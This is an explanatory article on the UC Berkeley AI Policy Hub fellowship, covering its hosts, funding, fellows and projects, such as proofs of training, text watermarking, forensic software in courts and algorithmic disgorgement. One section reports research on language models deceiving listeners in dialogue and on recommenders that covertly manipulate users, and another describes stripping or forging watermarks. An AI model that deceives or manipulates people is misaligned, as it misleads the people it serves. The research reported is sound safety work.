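# The UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub: a graduate fellowship in AI governance research

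## What was the AI Policy Hub, and how did the fellowship work?

The UC Berkeley AI Policy Hub was a fellowship for graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley. Each fellow spent an academic year on a research project about artificial intelligence and learned how to turn the findings into advice for policymakers. Two research centres, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) and the CITRIS Policy Lab, launched the Hub in March 2022. Three cohorts of six students completed the fellowship between autumn 2022 and spring 2025. No sign of a fourth cohort has appeared since.

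The fellows worked on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Governing AI takes both technical and policy knowledge, and few people have both. For example, one fellow in the first cohort studied algorithmic disgorgement, according to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *2022 Annual Report*. Under this legal remedy, a regulator that catches a company training a model on data it had no right to use can order the company to give up the model as well as the data. Regulators need computer science to know whether engineers can remove the influence of that data without retraining the model from scratch, and if they guess wrong, they may write an order that nobody can carry out. A computer scientist who knows the answer may not know what an enforceable order looks like or which agency would issue it.

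The Hub's founders wanted to train people who could work on both sides of that divide. Jessica Newman, who directed the Hub with Brandie Nonnecke, also called for looking far enough ahead that policies are "not out of date by the time they are enacted", as quoted in CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*. Two years later, CITRIS's *AI Policy Symposium showcases leading AI governance research* (2025) again described governance frameworks as struggling to keep up with the technology.

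### The two host centres

CLTC opened in 2015 and is part of Berkeley's School of Information. Its AI Security Initiative, which has studied AI risks and written guidance on managing them since 2019, ran CLTC's part in the Hub. In 2022, CLTC researchers Newman and Tony Barrett were advising the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, on its framework for managing AI risk. They were also leading work on a companion standard for general-purpose systems such as large language models.

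The CITRIS Policy Lab was part of the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), which serves the University of California campuses at Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz. CITRIS set up the lab in 2018 and now calls it CITRIS Tech Policy. Nonnecke, the lab's founding director, had co-chaired the working group whose recommendations on responsible AI the university adopted in 2021.

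Both centres had supported student research on AI policy before the Hub. For example, Ifejesu Ogunleye, who took a master's degree in development practice at Berkeley, held a human-rights fellowship that the CITRIS Policy Lab ran with the organisation Taraaz. Ogunleye was also a graduate researcher at the AI Security Initiative, where she wrote a CLTC paper on how people harmed by AI systems can seek redress. The Hub organised this kind of research into yearly cohorts, each ending with a public event.

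CITRIS posted the launch notice on 15 March 2022, promising a first cohort that autumn and quoting Nonnecke on the need for more "diverse perspectives" in AI policy (CITRIS, 2022). The hosts also drew on other parts of the university, including the law and technology centre, the public policy school and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which works on AI safety.

### A fellow's year

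CITRIS announced the first group of six fellows on 2 September 2022 and the third group of six on 3 September 2024, so selection was over by about the start of the academic year. How the directors chose the fellows is less clear. Searches found no call for applications, although CLTC may have posted one on its own site. CITRIS's public pages on the Hub don't list pay, weekly hours or any eligibility rules except that fellows were Berkeley graduate students.

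Each fellow then worked on a specialised topic and was expected to produce policy recommendations as well as research. The topics seem to have been the students' own, since CLTC introduced the first cohort by what each of them was already studying, and most were doctoral students with research under way. This makes it harder to tell how much credit the Hub deserves for a paper that a fellow published during or after the year, because the paper might well have existed without it.

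The fullest list of what fellows received is in *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), by the Hub's funder, the Future of Life Institute. It includes mentoring by faculty and staff, access to outside experts, hands-on training sessions, introductions to policymakers and a place on the programme of a public symposium. Eleven faculty members served as advisers over the three years, so if every fellow had one, some must have advised several fellows. Neither CITRIS nor the funder says how often fellows and advisers met, or which policymakers the fellows got to know.

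In autumn 2024, during the third cohort's year, CITRIS's *Policy* news list included four workshops on research communication and policy, but there is no evidence that they belonged to the fellowship. They covered explaining research to the public (4 October), using research to influence policy (11 October), giving guidance to policymakers (8 November) and taking part in legislative and regulatory processes (6 December, later rescheduled). CITRIS Policy Lab ran the series with two other Berkeley units and the Day One Project, a Federation of American Scientists scheme that helps researchers write policy memos. The lab's *Science Communication & Policy Impact Workshops* describes the series as open to University of California researchers in general, with faculty as the stated audience of the last workshop, and doesn't mention the Hub or its fellows. Fellows may have attended, since the lab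 was one of their hosts.

The year ended with a symposium in April, where the fellows presented their work. The first was held online on 20 April 2023, according to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Pamela Samuelson gave the keynotes. For the second, on 26 April 2024, CITRIS's *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium* (2024) listed two other Berkeley professors, Ken Goldberg and Niloufar Salehi, as speakers.

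The third keynote speaker, advertised for 22 April 2025 in CITRIS's *2025 UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium* (2025), was Gideon Lichfield, a former editor in chief of *Wired* who was then a technology policy fellow at Berkeley. CITRIS reported that policymakers attended along with technologists and academics, but not how many policymakers came or whether any of them acted on what they heard.

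### Who the fellows were

The table draws on CLTC's report for the first cohort and on CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* for the second. For the third, the degrees come from CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows* and the departments from CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* (2025). CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* lists "Zhouyan Lin", but the surname should be Liu, as in CLTC and later CITRIS notices. EECS stands for electrical engineering and computer sciences.

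| Cohort | Fellow | Department or school | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Alexander Asemota | Statistics | Doctorate |
| 2022–23 | Micah Carroll | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2022–23 | Angela Jin | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2022–23 | Zoe Kahn | School of Information | Doctorate |
| 2022–23 | Zhouyan Liu | Public policy | Master's |
| 2022–23 | Cedric Whitney | School of Information | Doctorate |
| 2023–24 | Marwa Abdulhai | EECS | Doctorate |
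| 2023–24 | Jessica Dai | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2023–24 | Ritwik Gupta | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2023–24 | Christian Ikeokwu | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2023–24 | Janiya Peters | School of Information | Doctorate |
| 2023–24 | Guru Vamsi Policharla | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2024–25 | Syomantak Chaudhuri | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2024–25 | Jaiden Fairoze | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2024–25 | Mengyu "Ruby" Han | Public policy | Master's |
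| 2024–25 | Audrey Mitchell | Law | J.D. (law degree) |
| 2024–25 | Ezinne Nwankwo | EECS | Doctorate |
| 2024–25 | Laura Pathak | Social welfare | Doctorate |

The Hub's fellows came from a fairly narrow range of departments, although its hosts called it interdisciplinary in almost everything they wrote about it. Ten of the 18 fellows came from EECS, three from the School of Information, two from public policy, and one each from statistics, law and social welfare. None came from economics, political science, sociology or philosophy, which are all relevant to how societies control a technology. Fifteen of the fellows were doctoral students.

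The fellows' fields also varied considerably from year to year. CITRIS's *Shaping Technology Policy* accurately describes the 2024–25 cohort as spanning fields from electrical engineering to social welfare, but five of the six fellows the year before were in EECS.

The projects were broader than a count of departments suggests, though. Jin, a computer scientist, studied how defence lawyers could test the statistical software that prosecutors rely on as evidence. Nwankwo, from the same department, worked on data-driven tools in social services. Neither subject fits within an engineering curriculum. A programme meant to carry technical research into policy also has a good reason to recruit engineers, who are the least likely to meet policymakers during an ordinary doctorate. So the claim holds up fairly well for what the fellows studied, but less well for which departments they came from. It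 is impossible to tell whether the imbalance came from the directors' choices or from who applied without knowing how many people applied from each department.

### Money, and what the funder cared about

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded at least part of the Hub. FLI's *2022 Grants* lists the Hub as a recipient but gives no amount, and neither does FLI's separate entry for the grant. For 2023, FLI records a recommended grant of $600,000.

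Dividing the FLI grant by six or twelve fellows would not reliably give the cost of a fellow, because FLI does not state the period the grant covered and the money may have paid for staff and events as well as students. CLTC also thanked several other donors in 2022 and 2023, and it is unclear whether any of their money reached the Hub.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is best known for its concern about the worst harms AI could cause. In its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), FLI's leaders singled out the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 nations acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Hub's fellow grantees in FLI's *2023 Grants* include the Center for AI Safety, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and Redwood Research, which works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

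Some of the fellows' projects would fit on that list, including one on deception by language models and another on the incentives of recommender systems to manipulate their users. But fellows also studied AI in legal proceedings, artists' resistance to image generators, and computer vision for disaster response, where the harms and benefits are more immediate and much smaller in scale than a catastrophe. The Hub's vision statement is similarly broad, covering inequity and division as well as violence.

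FLI's funding evidently did not limit the fellows to catastrophic risk, FLI's central concern. Its published summaries of the two grants specify no research topic and do not mention catastrophe, although the grant agreements could contain terms that the summaries omit. If anything, the hosts' language shifted toward that concern. At the launch in 2022, Nonnecke spoke of "safe and beneficial AI". CITRIS's March 2026 retrospective on the Hub opened with "potentially catastrophic risks", which describes only part of the fellows' work.

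### The retrospective and the Hub's present status

CITRIS published that look back, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, on 11 March 2026. The short notice counts three cohorts, 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisers. CITRIS credited the fellows with "actionable governance in niche career fields" and said their work had "helped to embed technical defense into national policy". The first claim is too vague to check. The second would be a considerable achievement for 18 students, but CITRIS names no policy, agency or fellow to support it and sends readers to CLTC for the research. As a host of the programme, CITRIS has reason to be generous, so the claim needs to be checked against the individual projects.

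As of 28 October 2026, CITRIS had not announced the Hub's closure in the retrospective or elsewhere in its *Policy* news. It had also not announced a 2025–26 cohort or a spring 2026 symposium there, though it had announced the 2024–25 fellows and the 2024 and 2025 symposia. Probably no fellows started in autumn 2025, and the Hub looks at least dormant. CITRIS has since offered students other courses and fellowships in technology policy.

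Both of the Hub's directors appear to have left the posts they held when they ran it. Publishers Weekly's *Don't Give In to FOMO* reported on 16 June 2025 that Nonnecke had recently left the CITRIS Policy Lab to become senior director of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology governance non-profit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Brandie Nonnecke* lists all three of Nonnecke's Berkeley posts as former. The third cohort had given its final presentations about two months before the Publishers Weekly report. No source connects Nonnecke's move with the absence of a fourth cohort, and the timing alone does not establish a connection.

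It is less clear whether Newman has left, and no announcement of a departure has turned up. An undated biography, *Jessica Newman*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still describes Newman as director of the AI Security Initiative and co-director of the Hub. But Berkeley was recruiting a director for the initiative in early 2026, and Nada Madkour, a specialist in AI standards, now gives that title in an online profile. UC Berkeley's job advert, *Program Director, AI Security Initiative*, set a first review date of 17 March 2026, six days after the retrospective appeared. The job covers budgets, fundraising, original research and supervising graduate student researchers, and the advert does not mention the AI Policy Hub.

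## What did the fellows contribute to checking and measuring AI systems?

Eight of the 18 fellows did mainly technical work, and four of them worked on problems that regulators will face when they try to enforce rules on AI. Guru Vamsi Policharla studied how a company could prove that it trained a model the way it claims. Jaiden Fairoze worked on signatures that show which company's model produced a text. Micah Carroll and Marwa Abdulhai tried to define manipulation and deception precisely enough to measure them. CITRIS wrote in its retrospective that the fellows brought "technical defense" into national policy. If they did, it was most likely through this work, but no record has turned up of a government or standards body using any of the results.

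### Proving how a company trained a model

To judge whether a model is fair, an auditor would ideally inspect the training data, the training procedure and the finished model. But companies don't want to hand over trade secrets, and they usually pay the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to go easy on them. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024), a short summary for general readers, gives the example of a health insurer. The US Affordable Care Act lets insurers base premiums on only five things: location, age, tobacco use, the category of plan and whether it covers dependents. Because location and age can reveal a good deal about a customer's race or sex, the auditor needs to examine the whole training process, not just the list of inputs.

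In the full research paper, which has the same title, Garg, Goel, Policharla and colleagues defined a "zero-knowledge proof of training". It lets a company prove to an auditor that it followed a stated training procedure without revealing the data or the model.

The company first makes a cryptographic commitment to its data and another to its model. These commitments hide the data and the model, but the company can't change either one later. The company then has to prove that the committed model came from running the stated procedure on the committed data.

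To do this, the company's computer simulates a group of participants, 512 in the tests, who carry out the training together. Each participant gets only a coded share of the data, and a limited set of shares reveals nothing about the original. The company commits to a record of what each participant did, and the auditor examines about 64 of these records, chosen at random. The calculation still comes out right if up to half of the participants make errors, so the company would have to falsify more than half of the records to fake the result. Each record the auditor picks would then have at least an even chance of being false, and the chance of picking no false records would be about 1 in 2^64, or one in 18 billion billion.

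Sending the records in full would make the proof as large as the computation itself, so Garg and colleagues replaced much of each record with a short proof that its additions and multiplications are correct. Cryptographers had already developed this kind of proof. Using only short proofs would have taken too much time and memory. One earlier system ran out of memory on a training set of 2,000 examples.

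The team tested the method on logistic regression, a simple type of model that adds up weighted factors about, say, a loan applicant to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Training repeats one step over batches of records:

new w = w − (a/B) · Xᵀ(f(Xw) − y)

Here w holds the weights, X is a batch of B records (ᵀ swaps its rows and columns), y holds the correct answers and a sets the size of each adjustment. The function f turns a weighted sum into a probability. Almost everything in this step is addition and multiplication, which suits the method. The exception is f, normally a smooth curve that would take a lot of computation to prove. The team replaced it with three straight lines: 0 below −1/2, 1 above 1/2, and x + 1/2 in between. A company would have to train its model with the same simplification.

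The largest test used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB of data. These were the costs that Garg and colleagues reported:

| Stage | Company's time | Auditor's time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing random numbers, before any data arrive | Not measured | Not measured | Under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Checking the committed data | 3,690 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5.3 MB |
| Proving the training | 518 seconds | 24 seconds | 196 MB |

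Ordinary training on the same data took about one second, so the two timed stages took the company about 4,200 times as long. At that ratio, a model that took a month to train would need 350 years of proving. The auditor's work takes under half a minute. A company could reuse the data checks for another model trained on the same data.

A valid proof of training doesn't show that the data were accurate, representative or lawfully obtained, or that the resulting model treats people fairly. It also doesn't show that the company uses the same model on its customers, which would take a further proof for each answer the model gives. Policharla's summary describes proofs about the data and about customers' queries as feasible parts of the same framework, but the experiment measured only the proof of training. The insurer's regulator would still have to decide what counts as an unfair use of a customer's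 location, then write that rule in a form a computer can check.

Researchers have since moved beyond logistic regression. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea and describes a later system, Kaizen, that aims to make such proofs practical for neural networks. The survey still rates training as substantially harder to prove than a model's individual answers. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

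*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends this work to large language models but proves something narrower. It shows an auditor that a committed model gets a stated score on a chosen set of texts, or how two versions of the model compare. Garg and colleagues had criticised an earlier system on similar grounds, because a good score doesn't show that the company followed privacy or fairness rules during training. So a full proof of how a company trained one of the largest models still looks impractical.

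Policharla's paper is clearly a fellowship project, since its acknowledgements list the AI Policy Hub fellowship among the sources of support. But the summary appeared on 1 January 2024, about four months into the fellowship year, so much of the research probably came before the fellowship. The team tried to connect the work to regulation in a talk, *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, for which they sorted uses of AI by the risk categories of the EU AI Act, with facial recognition and exam grading among the high-risk ones. However, Policharla noted that the technical means of complying with the Act were still unspecified, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) treats audits of this kind as a future possibility.

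### Tracing a text to its source

A regulator may also want to know whether a particular company's model wrote a text. AI companies can watermark text by hiding a pattern in the word choices that readers don't notice. In most schemes the same secret key creates and detects the pattern, so only the company can check a text. That is awkward in a court case over something harmful the model wrote, because the company would be giving evidence about itself. It is also awkward for a patient, who would have to send a medical summary to the company to find out whether AI wrote it. Publishing the key would let anyone check a text, but it would also let anyone forge the watermark.

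Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, solved this problem with a digital signature. The company signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which is useless for signing. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), this was the first publicly detectable scheme that anyone had proposed. It works as follows:

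1. The model writes a short opening block of text as it normally would, 16 or 32 characters long in the tests.
2. The company's software computes a hash of the block, which is a kind of digital fingerprint, and signs it with the secret key. The signature is 328 bits long, or 360 with some redundancy for correcting errors. The software scrambles these bits so that they look random.
3. The model writes another block, and the software hashes it down to a single bit, 0 or 1. If that bit matches the next bit of the signature, the block stays. If not, the model tries again, and on average it needs two tries.
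4. The model and software repeat this until the text carries the whole signature.

To check a text, a reader's software hashes the blocks to recover the bits, unscrambles them and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the opening block. This took about a hundredth of a second when the signature's starting point was given. Without that, the software has to try each possible starting point.

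Sometimes the model has almost no choice of words. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certain to be "Rex", even if that word gives the wrong bit. The error correction lets the software accept a couple of wrong bits in such places.

Even the most compact version of the signature needed more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 750 English words, which is too long for an email or a social media post. The signature didn't seem to make the writing worse. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, gave marked and unmarked texts similar average scores, between 27 and 40 out of 100. But the scores varied so widely that the test could have missed a small loss of quality.

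Paraphrasing destroys the signature. Each bit depends on the exact characters in its block and in all the signature blocks before it, so changing one word early on turns the rest of the signature into noise. The error correction can't repair that much damage. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if a long stretch of text, about twice the length of one signature, survives word for word, and they acknowledge that the watermark is easy to remove.

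A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that a text came from the company, but the lack of one does little to show that it didn't. This weakens one of the team's proposed uses, which was to let a company disown text that lacks its watermark. Someone could generate a defamatory article with the company's model, reword it and publish it, and the company could then cite the missing watermark to deny that its model wrote the article.

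During an internship at Google DeepMind, Fairoze looked for a sturdier design, this time for images. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) proposed signing an embedding, a short numerical summary of the picture that should stay nearly the same after cropping or compression. An ordinary image watermark would carry both the embedding and the signature. The team proved that this would work if embeddings were reliable enough. But attackers can alter a different picture until its embedding matches, which would let them move a genuine signature onto a fake. The researchers concluded that a practical version would need a major advance in deep learning.

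The problem was still open in October 2026. Milis, Sander and colleagues wrote in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) that no cryptographic scheme was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. They instead studied statistical watermarks, the type companies use. Their texts averaged about 360 tokens, too short to hold even one of Fairoze's signatures.

In their tests, rephrasing a text with another language model removed the watermark in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the scheme, without access to a detector. Forgery by rephrasing succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases without a detector, but in 6% to 79% with a public detector that returned a score for every token. With a detector that returned only yes or no, the success rate was about 1% or less.

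Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing one of them. An attacker who uses the public detector to tamper with a text disturbs only the public half, and the company can spot the mismatch. For short texts, this is probably more practical than Fairoze's scheme. However, only the company can run the full check, so a court would again rely on the company's word.

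These questions now matter for compliance because, as Milis and colleagues note, rules in the European Union, California and India require watermarks on AI-generated content. There is no sign that any of these jurisdictions adopted Fairoze's method. The text watermark is related work, not a confirmed fellowship project. The paper first appeared in October 2023, a year before Fairoze became a fellow, and its acknowledgements don't mention the Hub. Its subject is close to that of the fellowship project, though, which CITRIS Policy Lab describes as cryptographic methods for verifying the provenance of AI systems.

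### Defining manipulation and deception

Proofs and signatures can settle whether a company did something specific, but rules against manipulation are harder to check because people disagree about what manipulation is. Carroll worked on this problem in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which came out in March 2023, during the fellowship year. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity gave Carroll's fellowship topic as the incentives of recommender systems to manipulate users, so it is reasonable to count the paper as a fellowship project.

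Carroll and co-authors describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focus on cases where no human meant to manipulate anyone. For example, a video recommender that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users if people with narrower, more predictable tastes watch more. It has intent, as they use the word, if it picks videos as steps towards changing users' tastes, rather than changing them by accident. It is covert if users don't realise this is happening, whereas explaining it to them would be closer to persuasion. Whether the recommender does harm depends on how the changes affect users.

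In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure deception by "belief misalignment", which is how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth after hearing the speaker, regardless of the speaker's intent. Suppose a house is small, and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is large. If the seller calls it "quite spacious" and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%, the statement counts as deceptive because the buyer is now further from the truth.

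An earlier measure, from a 2024 paper by Abdulhai with Carroll, captured only how far the belief moved. It would have given the same score to an honest seller whose answer lowered the estimate to 10%. The newer measure corrects this, and it matched human judgements of deception more closely than any other measure the team tried.

In the experiment, one language model played a speaker with a goal, such as getting the buyer to come to a house showing, and another played a trusting listener. A third model, given the true facts, judged the conversation. The team ran four kinds of dialogue and compared eight models. The models deceived in about 26% of their turns without being told to. Telling them to deceive raised deceptiveness by up to 31% over the baseline. Models trained on human feedback, the standard method for making chatbots helpful and safe, still deceived at an average rate of 43%.

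The team then trained a model with a reward for avoiding deception over a whole conversation, which cut deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Some of that improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the measure, because the team used belief misalignment in both training and evaluation. The 26% figure may not apply to most chatbot conversations, because the prompts gave the model a salesperson's motive, though they didn't ask for lies. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which newer systems have long since replaced, so the rates are little evidence of how current ones behave.

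Either definition would be difficult to put into law, because courts usually look for intent in a person, and in the cases that concerned Carroll no person had it. A company could truthfully say that nobody there planned to manipulate users, and the regulator would have to find the intent in the software. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a proposal that a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects an objective. It also discusses a more detailed test, under which a system aims at an outcome if it had other options, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there and stands to gain from it. An investigator could probably establish from the outside that a recommender had other videos to offer. Showing that it predicted the effect on a user's tastes would be much harder, and might require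 access to the model's internal workings.

Judging a system by its effect on the listener, as Abdulhai's measure does, would avoid that problem. But it would treat an honest mistake like a lie, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether unintended deception is deception. It also requires someone to know the truth, which the researchers did because they had invented the house. A consumer protection agency could check the claims of a shop's chatbot by looking up the products, but it could not check a chatbot that discusses contested political questions this way.

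*Strengthening the EU AI Act* offered its definitions to lawmakers, which isn't evidence that they used them. Abdulhai's 2025 paper has a closer link to government because co-author Yarin Gal lists the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation, but that doesn't show that the institute uses the paper's measure. The paper came out more than a year after Abdulhai's fellowship ended, so it is related work, though it continues the fellowship project, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity described as new methods to prevent deception in language models.

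### The other technical projects

The Hub's hosts described the remaining four projects only briefly. Alexander Asemota, in the first cohort, studied how to evaluate "counterfactual" explanations of automated decisions. From such an explanation, a rejected loan applicant could learn what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. Ritwik Gupta worked on computer vision that could help first responders after a disaster. Christian Ikeokwu looked for ways to strengthen the safety mechanisms in generative AI models. Syomantak Chaudhuri studied how users could set their own level of privacy without making a model less reliable. The work used differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person.

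## What did the fellows learn about AI in courts, public services and law enforcement?

The other ten fellows mostly studied the people and institutions that have to deal with AI systems. Three published papers that thank the Hub for its support. Angela Jin found that defence lawyers often can't test the software that helps convict their clients, sometimes because nobody tells them that the police used it. Cedric Whitney argued that companies can weaken a strong American penalty for misusing personal data by training their models on artificial data. Jessica Dai showed that individual complaints, taken together, can reveal which groups a system harms, as long as no group is much more willing to complain than the others.

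### Defence lawyers and forensic software

American police and prosecutors use software to match faces, locate gunshots and interpret DNA. When the software makes a mistake, the defendant's lawyer usually has to show it. Many defendants can't afford a lawyer and rely on public defenders, whom the state pays. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people about how defense lawyers challenge this software in practice. Thirteen were public defenders, nine of them with more than ten years' experience. The others were two technologists, a scientist and an expert in technology law, all of whom had helped public defenders. The interviews ran from December 2022, during Jin's fellowship year, to the following August.

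The defenders had particular trouble with facial recognition. An officer runs a photo of an unknown suspect through the software, picks one face from the list of possible matches and passes it to a detective as a lead. The detective shows a witness six photos, including that one. If the witness picks it, the police make an arrest, and the prosecution presents only the witness's identification at trial. A defence lawyer can ask for a hearing on whether evidence is reliable enough for a jury, but only if the prosecution plans to use that evidence at trial. The software's output doesn't qualify because the prosecution doesn't present it, even though the witness might never have seen the defendant's face without it. One defender had asked judges to extend these hearings to investigative leads, and most had refused. Five interviewees believed that police departments deliberately hid their use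 of facial recognition.

With DNA, the problem is more often that lawyers and jurors misread the result. When a sample mixes several people's DNA, a laboratory may use "probabilistic genotyping" software, which compares two explanations of the sample. The result might be that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant and two strangers left the DNA than if three strangers did. Some lawyers who read such a statement didn't realise that software had produced it. Defenders also said that jurors treat a large number as near certainty. But if 10,000 other people were each as likely as the defendant to have left the DNA before the test was considered, a result of 1,000 would still make it about ten times more likely that one of them left it than that the defendant did.

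The number also depends on which explanations the laboratory compares, and the laboratory usually tests the prosecution's. A defence lawyer might want to know how the number would change if the DNA came from the defendant's brother, since brothers share much of their DNA. Defenders rarely have the software to test this themselves. They can ask the laboratory to run it again, but several said the laboratories they had dealt with sided with prosecutors. One described laboratories that often told prosecutors about such requests, which can reveal the defence's strategy.

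Other information was secret or didn't exist. Companies refused to release their code, saying it was a trade secret. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, barred an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. One interviewee asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another described police who had to keep only the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results.

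Even a successful challenge might not help the next defendant. When defenders came close to examining the software, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. Defense lawyers have a duty to accept the outcome that is best for their client, so nobody finds out whether the software works. Defenders also struggled to find independent experts, because many people who understand the software are employed by its makers or the government.

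Jin and Salehi recommend that independent testers rigorously evaluate forensic software before anyone uses it in a criminal case. They want the tests to match real conditions, such as the tall buildings and traffic noise around a city's gunshot detectors, and they want public defenders to help design the tests. They also recommend that lawmakers writing laws on forensic software consider tools that influence a case without becoming evidence. For facial recognition, this last change seems the most urgent, because better tests don't help a lawyer who doesn't know about the search or has no right to challenge it.

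The study can't show how common these problems are, because Jin and Salehi recruited the interviewees through a mailing list and professional contacts. They didn't interview judges, jurors, prosecutors or laboratory staff, so the study reports only what defence lawyers believe about jurors' thinking. But some obstacles, such as the rule on hearings, follow from how courts define evidence, so a representative sample isn't needed to establish them.

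The researchers planned to turn the findings into policy proposals, but it is unclear whether any court or legislature has acted on them. The paper takes its definition of forensic software from the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a 2021 bill in Congress. Jin was already working on the subject before the fellowship, and co-wrote a 2022 paper on letting the defence choose difficult test cases for such software. Some of the interviews used storyboards based on that idea.

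Audrey Mitchell, a law student in the third cohort, studied safeguards for AI in legal proceedings. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's podcast (2025) described Mitchell's research as covering how AI is changing civil and criminal litigation. Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025) reported that 38 California courts used generative AI or planned to. Under the state's model guidelines, court users were to keep confidential information out of public AI systems, check the output for accuracy and disclose when AI had produced a substantial part of something shown to the public. Nothing connects Mitchell's research with the guidelines, which appeared in February 2025, midway through the fellowship.

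### Ordering a company to delete its model

Whitney studied algorithmic disgorgement, the remedy that forces a company to give up a model it built on improperly obtained data. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the remedy dates back to a 2019 order by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. The order covered both the data and "any algorithms or equations" that came from them.

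A later case shows how the remedy works. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, and in 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC's complaint, the company later told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they turned it on, but it was on by default, and until April 2019 only users in three US states and the European Union could turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum took millions of faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition, which it sold to other businesses, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

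Everalbum settled in January 2021. It had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces from users who hadn't consented, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC later made the settlement final in a 4-0 vote. Losing a model can hurt a technology company more than a fine, because the model may be what the company sells and why investors back it.

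The FTC makes companies delete models so that they can't keep using or profiting from data they collected deceptively, as Whitney and Norman explain in *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024). An order to remove only the affected users' data from a model would be very hard to carry out. No single weight in the trained model holds a particular user's photo. An engineer can't just subtract the photo's effect either, because each adjustment to the weights during training starts from the result of the last, so every later adjustment would have been different without the photo. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is expensive for a large model. Researchers are looking for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists among Whitney's subjects in its profile *Cedric Whitney*.

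Deleting the whole model avoids that problem but creates others, as Whitney and Norman point out. The company needs good records of which data went into which models, and many companies don't keep them. The regulator also needs to confirm that the company has deleted everything. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms. An outsider would struggle to check this, since a company can keep a copy of a model anywhere. A proof of training, the subject of Guru Vamsi Policharla's fellowship, might show that a replacement model used only permitted data, but not that the old model was gone.

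Whitney and Norman's main concern is synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones. A company can make synthetic faces by altering real photos, by using a generative model trained on real photos, or by assembling a face from adjustable features, as players do with video game characters. Altered and generated faces still derive from real people, but after several rounds of copying and mixing, the company may no longer know which people. An assembled face may not belong to anyone who has used the company's product. The FTC has usually based its cases on deceptive data collection on missing consent, so it would find such cases harder to bring in either situation.

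The FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid because its facial recognition system falsely identified people from some protected groups as likely criminals. Rite Aid had trained the system on footage from its stores without the customers' consent. Whitney and Norman point out that the FTC could have acted on the missing consent alone, before the system harmed anyone. If Rite Aid had trained the system on synthetic faces, the agency would have had to show that it treated people unfairly. The FTC was able to show this for Rite Aid, which had skipped even basic risk checks, but a more careful company might be harder to catch.

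The argument is strongest for altered and generated faces, which still use real people's photos without their consent. It is weaker for assembled faces. If the people whose scans supplied the features had agreed, the company would have deceived nobody, and the FTC would lose only a convenient way to address a different harm. Whitney and Norman reply that such consent is ambiguous at best.

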